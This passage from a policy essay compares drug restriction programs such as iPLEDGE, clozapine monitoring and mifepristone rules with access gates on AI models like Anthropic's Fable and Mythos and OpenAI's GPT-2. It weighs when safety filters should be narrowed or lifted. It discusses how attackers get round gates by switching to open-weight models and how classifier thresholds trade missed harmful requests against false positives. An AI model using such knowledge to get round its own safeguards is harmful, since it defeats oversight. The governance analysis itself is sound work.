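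Nobody knows the real figure, since Xyrem has never been sold without restrictions. It could be higher than 2%. American shops sold GHB openly as a bodybuilding supplement until 1990, and a clean product of known strength would appeal to people who now buy it from dealers. The low diversion rate can't rule this out, because it covers only the bottles that went through the program.

### Isotretinoin without a prescription

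Patients can also avoid iPLEDGE by buying isotretinoin online. FDA put up a web page warning against this in March 2007, a year after the program began. In *Assessing the availability of the teratogenic drug isotretinoin outside the pregnancy prevention programme* (2014), Lagan and colleagues surveyed online pharmacies and found that many would sell the drug without a prescription, often with little information about avoiding pregnancy.

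This shows that a substitute exists but not how many people use it. There is no good before-and-after comparison of online sales. iPLEDGE's registry misses some pregnancies even among enrolled patients, and it cannot track buyers who never enrolled.

Even a small number of women leaving the program to buy the drug online could cancel the benefit of a new rule. Suppose the rule prevents ten pregnancies a year among the program's 150,000 women, and that 1 in 1,000 women in the program becomes pregnant during treatment, compared with 10 in 1,000 who buy online without tests or counselling. If the rule annoyed about 1,100 women, fewer than 1% of patients, enough to make them buy online, the extra pregnancies would cancel the gain. The registry would still record an improvement because it would miss pregnancies among women who had left the program.

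### What carries over to AI

An AI developer can easily make the mistake of judging a gate only by what happens on its own product. Anthropic can count the exploit requests that Fable blocks, much as Purdue could point to falling misuse of OxyContin, but neither number measures the change in total harm. For AI, that requires counting attacks made with any model. The differences between states also support the earlier point that a gate does the most good against people who have no other way to get what it restricts.

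Substitution could make AI misuse harder for investigators to stop, because an attacker who switches from a hosted model to a downloaded one escapes the developer's logs. But the substitute is usually a weaker model, whereas heroin was deadlier than the pills it replaced. There is no evidence yet that gates have caused more harm by pushing attackers to substitutes than they have prevented.

Graham and colleagues' account of Opana ER suggests that closing one source at a time can lead people to move from one substitute to the next. This is another reason for leading developers to gate the same capability together.

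Attackers want to cause harm, while most patients want to avoid it, and even people who crushed OxyContin wanted the high but not the overdose. This difference doesn't always make attackers more likely to find a substitute. Many OxyContin users were dependent on opioids and had to find a replacement within hours, whereas a teenager who asks Fable for malware out of curiosity may give up after a refusal. Substitution is therefore likely to be lower among casual attackers than among opioid users, and higher among professionals.

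Drug supplies also run out, and methamphetamine producers need more precursors for every batch, so the 1995 crackdown could hurt an existing market. Copied weights don't get used up, so a crackdown on the developer of a public model couldn't produce even an 18-month shortage.

Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor requests to their hosted models and cut off a user in the middle of an attack, whereas Purdue couldn't tell which customers were crushing their pills. A gate on a hosted model could therefore be much more precise than any of these drug controls, but only for people who keep using that model.

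## When a gate should be narrowed or lifted

OpenAI lifted its restriction on GPT-2 completely in November 2019, nine months after first withholding the full model, and it published its reasons.

When OpenAI released the second-largest version of GPT-2 in August 2019, it said it expected to release the full model within a few months, unless a research partner's findings or misuse of the version already published changed its mind. It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so it couldn't keep the model scarce for long.

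By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the August version. Other developers had already released larger models. OpenAI also hoped that publishing the weights would help researchers detect text generated by GPT-2.

OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI seems to have released the full model mainly because withholding it no longer achieved much.

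The Cornell scores also show how releasing a model in stages can make the last stage look harmless. The full model scored 0.19 points above the August version but 0.84 above the May version. If OpenAI had considered going straight from the May version to the full model, the same survey would have been much less reassuring.

### How Anthropic opened its gate in 2026

Anthropic has relaxed its restrictions on Mythos-class models in several steps, though it briefly tightened them in July, when it brought Fable back with a stricter cybersecurity filter.

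| Month in 2026 | Who could do what | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Only Glasswing's partners could use a Mythos-class model | Starting point |
| June | Anyone could use Fable 5, with broad filters | The filter |
| August | Fable answered most everyday biology and medical questions | The filter |
| September | Anyone could search source code for flaws with Fable 5.1 | The filter, Anthropic's rules and probably the competition |
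| November | Vetted security teams and biologists could apply for Mythos 5.2 | The checks on users |

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company hoped in April to release models like Mythos Preview to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Release depended only on those safeguards, not on rivals catching up or Glasswing's partners finishing their repairs. By June, Anthropic judged the safeguards robust enough. The model itself was no less dangerous, since Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

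The August change also came from retraining the filter's classifier, which caused about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic still believed that Fable could give a malicious user significant uplift, so it kept professional biology gated.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't include the number it missed. That number matters because a developer can cut false positives either by building a better classifier or by setting the old one to flag fewer requests. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 harmless requests and all ten harmful ones. A better classifier might flag 150 harmless requests and still catch all ten harmful ones. The old classifier, set to flag fewer requests, might also flag 150 harmless ones but catch only seven harmful ones. Both changes would cut false positives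 by 85%, but only the first would do so without missing more harmful requests.

The September figure has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the new cybersecurity safeguards as blocking 60% fewer false positives, and elsewhere as intervening about 60% less often per session in the company's programming tool, Claude Code. These are different measurements, because some interventions are correct. Part of the drop came from a rule change. Anthropic began allowing people to search for vulnerabilities, so interventions would have fallen even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

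Anthropic justified the new rule by the defensive value of finding flaws. A better reason was probably that other models could already find them. Open models were good at it, and the weights of GLM-5.3 had come out days earlier. Anthropic's own Opus 5 had allowed searches of source code since 24 July, according to the security company MindFort. Fable 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor, so the change can't have been made because the model was less dangerous.

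Fable 5.1 still hands over requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or scan binaries, which are compiled programs without readable source code. The rule on binaries makes some sense as a rough check on users, because a company usually has the source code of its own product, while an outsider often has only the compiled version. The rule doesn't help with open-source software, since attackers can read that code too.

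OpenAI, Anthropic's leading American rival, gave it no reason to loosen its gate. On the same day, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its next model had reached the company's highest level of cybersecurity danger. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full capabilities.

However, customers were pressing for change, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the September release as a response to their concerns about price, privacy and safeguards. A developer hears from customers frustrated by its gate but rarely learns of the attacks the gate prevented. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to favour opening a gate too early, unless the developer profits from keeping the capability scarce.

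By November, Anthropic was opening the gate mainly by admitting more people, and the gated capability had grown. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, one of its cybersecurity tests, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 also beat Mythos 5.1 at designing proteins that bind to a target, 82.6% to 79.1%.

So an Opus model had overtaken the Mythos model that Anthropic was restricting in September. If Mythos 5.1 needed a gate because of what it could do, Opus 5.5 needs one too, and Anthropic does require security teams to apply for access to its advanced cyber capabilities. As cheaper models improve, a developer has to either extend the gate to them or decide that the old level of capability no longer needs one.

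In none of these announcements did Anthropic point to a measured fall in harm.

### What safety policies say about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an explicit rule for lowering safeguards. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing danger of this kind, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new one. Another developer might release such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then reduce its own requirements, but only if it:

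- rigorously confirms that the other release has happened
- judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up

Fortune (2025) reported that some safety and security experts praised OpenAI for publishing the revised framework at all, while others worried that the company would consider releasing a very dangerous model because a rival had released one first.

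When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. This is part of an ordinary assessment and requires no public acknowledgement. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without invoking the rule that is supposed to govern such cases, so this less noticeable part of the framework may matter more than the rule itself.

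The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since it would be adding little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's rule may change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was replacing the framework because it no longer fitted the models OpenAI was building (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

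### When each release excuses the next

A developer can reasonably consider what competitors have released when deciding whether to keep a gate, because a gate does little good if everyone can get the same capability elsewhere. But this reasoning can lead one developer after another to drop its gate. One developer releases a capability, a second drops its gate because the capability is now available, and a third cites both to justify dropping its own.

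OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far it can loosen a gate when that developer runs a hosted model with real safeguards. If every company followed this rule, none would let its safeguards fall below those of the least careful one. The rule hardly limits anything after an open-weight release, because even a poor filter is more protective than none. OpenAI would then have to rely on its judgement that loosening the gate wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

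Developers could each show that their own release adds little risk, and so pass that test, while the releases together add a lot. If each release raises the overall risk by 5%, which a developer might reasonably call insignificant, the risk more than doubles after 15 releases (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08).

Developers can also use their own earlier releases to excuse a new one. OpenAI compared the full GPT-2 with a version it had published three months before, and the baseline of the jailbreak severity scale shifts in the same way.

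Measuring against a fixed baseline would show the total increase in risk. OpenAI already does this for part of its assessment, comparing the help a model gives novices who want to make biological weapons with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. On that comparison, a model doesn't become safe just because others have caught up. A developer could report the increase in risk since a fixed date, which would help a government judge whether the whole industry needs new rules. It could also report the increase since its rivals' latest releases, which would help it decide whether its own gate still works.

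It would also help to treat hosted and open-weight competitors differently. A rival can later fix a weak filter on a hosted model, but it can't take back published weights. A jailbreak of a rival's hosted model is therefore a poor reason to remove a gate permanently.

### FDA's test for ending a restriction

US law lets FDA require a REMS, a safety program that restricts some dangerous drugs, only when it is needed to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. For the strictest programs, FDA must also find that it would otherwise have to refuse or withdraw approval. The restrictions must be proportionate to a specific serious risk and must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug, particularly for people who are seriously ill or live far from medical care. FDA can order a manufacturer to change or remove restrictions to keep the drug's benefits greater than its risks, or to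 reduce the burden on the health system.

FDA can end a program once the drug's benefits would outweigh its risks without it, even if the drug hasn't become safe and the program still prevents some harm. Suppose a drug does 100 units of good, and its restrictions reduce the harm it does from 30 units to 20 but place a burden of 5 units on patients. The break-even formula used for AI gates would favour keeping the program, since it prevents 10 units of harm and adds a burden of 5. Under FDA's test the program isn't necessary, because the drug's 100 units of good outweigh the 30 units of harm it would do without restrictions.

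FDA's test would be far too lenient if a developer applied it to a whole AI model. Claude's value to accountants could outweigh the harm from the exploits it writes, but that wouldn't justify letting everyone use it to write exploits. The test makes more sense if the developer counts only the benefits and harms of the gated capability.

### Clozapine and alosetron

The FDA ended the clozapine program in 2025, although the drug could still destroy patients' white blood cells. The agency concluded that the program was no longer needed for the drug's benefits to outweigh that risk, and that ending it would reduce the burden on the health system and make the drug easier to get. Its outside advisers had voted 14 to 1 against the program's main requirements in November 2024. Doctors had decades of experience with the risk, which is highest in the first months of treatment.

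FDA still recommends the blood tests, but a missing result no longer stops the pharmacy from supplying the drug. This formal change altered less than it seemed to, because FDA had already relaxed the rule in practice. A new computer system for the program failed in November 2021, so FDA announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule against dispensing without the system's authorisation. It never fully resumed enforcement.

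The FDA approved alosetron, sold as Lotronex, in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. Some patients developed ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel gets too little blood, or dangerous complications of constipation, and several died. The manufacturer withdrew the drug that November.

Patients for whom nothing else had worked campaigned to get the drug back. The FDA agreed in June 2002, but only for women with severe symptoms who hadn't responded to other treatments, and at a lower starting dose. Doctors had to enrol and attest that they were qualified to prescribe it, patients signed an agreement, and pharmacists looked for a sticker on each prescription. The FDA later loosened these rules and eventually dropped the program, but kept a prominent warning on the label.

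The restrictions didn't eliminate the side effects. In the American Journal of Gastroenterology, Chang and colleagues (2010) estimated a rate of about one case of ischaemic colitis per 1,000 patient-years under the program. But doctors were using the drug better. They prescribed it to fewer people, who had more to gain, and knew when to stop it. The program gave them time to learn this, much as a capability gate can give software companies time to fix their software.

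The restrictions on both drugs were lifted because doctors could do on their own most of what the program had forced them to do, not because an equivalent was available elsewhere. A developer's decision to lift a gate is harder, because it can't expect someone who wants to write ransomware to follow a warning.

### Mifepristone in Canada and the United States

Mifepristone, used with a second drug, ends an early pregnancy. When it became available in Canada in January 2017, doctors faced special rules on training, registration and dispensing. By November, Canada had removed these restrictions, and doctors and nurse practitioners could prescribe it like other medicines.

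Schummers and colleagues (2022), in the New England Journal of Medicine, examined health records for abortions in Ontario from January 2012 to March 2020. They compared the five years before mifepristone arrived with the period after the restrictions ended:

| Measure | Before mifepristone | After restrictions ended |
|---|---|---|
| Abortions done with drugs | 2.2% | 31.4% |
| Severe adverse events | 0.03% | 0.04% |
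| Complications of any kind | 0.74% | 0.69% |

Neither safety measure changed materially. The rate of pregnancies continuing to delivery after an attempted abortion rose slightly, by 0.08 percentage points. The abortion rate kept falling, but more slowly than expected from the earlier trend.

This is good evidence that abortion in Ontario remained safe when doctors prescribed mifepristone normally. It is weaker evidence about the restrictions, because the study compares normal prescribing with an earlier period when mifepristone was unavailable and most abortions were surgical, not with restricted use of the drug. The restrictions also lasted less than a year, which left little time to measure their effect.

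In the United States, FDA stopped enforcing its rule that patients collect mifepristone in person in 2021 and formally removed it in January 2023. It still required a REMS, which kept certification for prescribers and added it for pharmacies. Opponents of the change want the in-person rule back. They argue that a remote prescriber can miss a pregnancy outside the womb, misjudge how far the pregnancy has advanced, or fail to notice that someone is coercing the patient. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and other supporters of wider access want FDA to end the remaining restrictions. They argue that serious complications are rare and that the rules make the drug harder to get without making it safer. Both sides have gone to court, and FDA began a new safety review in 2025.

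The two sides also disagree about what counts as harm. Many opponents consider abortion itself a harm, while many supporters think being unable to have one is a harm. A study of medical complications can't settle that disagreement. AI developers face a milder version of it when an approved government uses a gated model to attack another country's networks.

### Five criteria for opening a gate

These cases suggest five possible criteria: an equivalent capability is freely available, defences are in place, the filter can separate harmful from harmless use, measured harm is low, and the developer can reverse the change. Here is how they apply to two decisions already made and two that Anthropic still faces:

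| Decision | Equivalent available? | Defences in place? | Can the filter separate uses? | Measured harm low? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the full GPT-2 | Nearly | No | No filter | No strong evidence of misuse | No |
| Letting everyone search source code with Fable | Largely | Partly | Poorly | Unknown | Yes |
| Letting everyone write exploits with Fable | Partly | Partly | Poorly | Unknown | Yes |
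| Letting everyone do professional biology with Fable | Little evidence of one | Few | Poorly | Unknown | The access, but not all the harm |

The strongest reason to lift a gate is that a free model offers an equivalent capability, and this can be enough without the other reasons. The free model is equivalent only if it can do the same task for the same kind of user. GLM-5.3 can build exploits on its own, but it is less capable than Mythos-class models, and a beginner may not be able to run it. Anthropic could reasonably stop blocking exploits that free models already write reliably, such as simple demonstrations of old flaws, while continuing to block harder ones. Open models lag by several months in cybersecurity, but that isn't evidence of how far they lag in biology.

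Defences can also justify narrowing or lifting a gate if they remove most of the danger. A patch does this for one flaw if people install it. It does little about the next flaw, so a successful round of patches isn't permanent protection against a model that keeps finding more. In biology, screening orders for synthetic DNA would help only if most suppliers took part, since an attacker needs only one that doesn't.

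A precise filter is a reason to narrow a gate rather than remove it. If the filter can let a doctor's question through and stop a request to modify a virus, keeping it barely affects the doctor. When the filter can't separate two uses, the developer can sometimes restrict users to the result that defenders need. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that a user who can receive only a patch or a security alert poses much less risk than one who can steer the model. A small company could then repair its own software without being able to use the model to write an exploit for someone else's.

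There may be few attacks under a gate because the capability isn't dangerous, or because the gate works. Deaths from clozapine's effect on the blood became rare while the monitoring program was running, but FDA couldn't tell from that alone what would happen without it. Widening access in stages would give a developer a comparison, but this won't work for a rare catastrophe. If unrestricted access caused one disaster every 20 years on average, the developer would have about a 95% chance of seeing none in the first year.

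### What it is worth to be able to go back

A developer doesn't need to be as sure about lifting a gate if it can reverse the decision, though reversibility alone isn't a reason to lift the gate. In the earlier example, a working gate prevents 80 units of harm a month but imposes 20 on legitimate users. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether the gate still works. If the gate has become useless, lifting it gains 20 units a month, or 240 over a year. If it still works, lifting it loses a net 60 a month, or 720 over a year. The developer should then lift the gate only if it is at least 75% sure that the gate has become useless.

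Suppose that the developer would notice a mistake and restore the gate after one month. It could then lose at most 60 units, and lifting the gate is worthwhile even if it is only 20% sure. This is a strong argument for experiments with hosted models. *Staged release* suggests giving extra access first to trusted users, or to a group small enough for the developer to monitor closely, which would further reduce the loss from a mistake.

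The calculation depends on the developer noticing the mistake within a month. Hackers may wait longer than that before using an exploit, and the developer may never learn which model helped them. In biology, someone who has learned how to modify a virus will still know how after the developer withdraws access.

A leak can also make a reversible decision permanent. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

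### Setting a review date

US law normally requires manufacturers to assess a REMS after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year. FDA can end the assessments after three years if it decides that the risks are under control. Bad rules can last even with a timetable. The 19-day wait in iPLEDGE stayed in place for well over a decade before FDA told the manufacturers to end it.

A review every two or three months would be sensible for a cybersecurity gate, because open models catch up quickly. Eighteen months would be far too long. The developer would also hold an extra review whenever somebody publishes the weights of a much stronger model. At each review, it would repeat its comparison with free models, check how many harmless requests the gate was blocking, and publish both results. Biology reviews could be less frequent, because there is less sign so far that substitutes are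 close.

It would also help to write down in advance what would change the decision, as OpenAI did for GPT-2. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now commits the company to recording, for each model, the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold. The company could use the same document to record when its reasons for a restriction would no longer hold, such as when a free model matches the gated one on a named test.

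Automatic expiry, which ends a gate unless the developer renews it, is a stronger measure. It is reasonable for gates on finding software flaws, but I am wary of it for biology, because a missed deadline could lift the gate before anyone had examined the danger.

 

### Who has to prove what, and who decides

A developer can't know much about a new capability on release day, so plausible evidence of serious harm should be enough to justify a gate at first. After a few months, the developer should have to show that the gate still prevents harm. Otherwise the restriction can last indefinitely because nobody can prove that removing it is safe. The law governing FDA's programs takes a similar approach, allowing a REMS only when necessary, but the fentanyl and isotretinoin programs continued for years while FDA waited for better data.

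The burden of proof should instead fall on those who want to lift a gate when a mistake could kill thousands of people and nobody could undo it. Anyone who wants to open virus design to the public, for example, should have to show that defences work or that the capability adds little to what people already have. This caution would hinder biologists, which is a good reason to give them verified access quickly.

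At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. These people know the model best, but they also know what a delayed release would cost the company. A company may also gain from keeping a gate if it sells access to the restricted model or wants to slow down a rival.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. Testers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut them off. Such a board could also review gates, hearing from security teams and biologists whom a gate excludes and from people who would suffer if the gate failed. It could publish its reasons for each decision.

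FDA's advisory committees work somewhat like this. They question the manufacturer and the agency in public and then vote, but FDA decides. Their vote on clozapine gave FDA independent support for ending a program that many doctors had long criticised. An AI board would need to meet much more often and have confidential access to the developer's tests of its filter. Developers could start by giving the board only the power to make recommendations, which they would have to answer in public within a few weeks. That wouldn't be enough for catastrophic risks, because a company could reject the advice and publish the weights the same day. A government would need the power to delay the release while a court or regulator examined the evidence.
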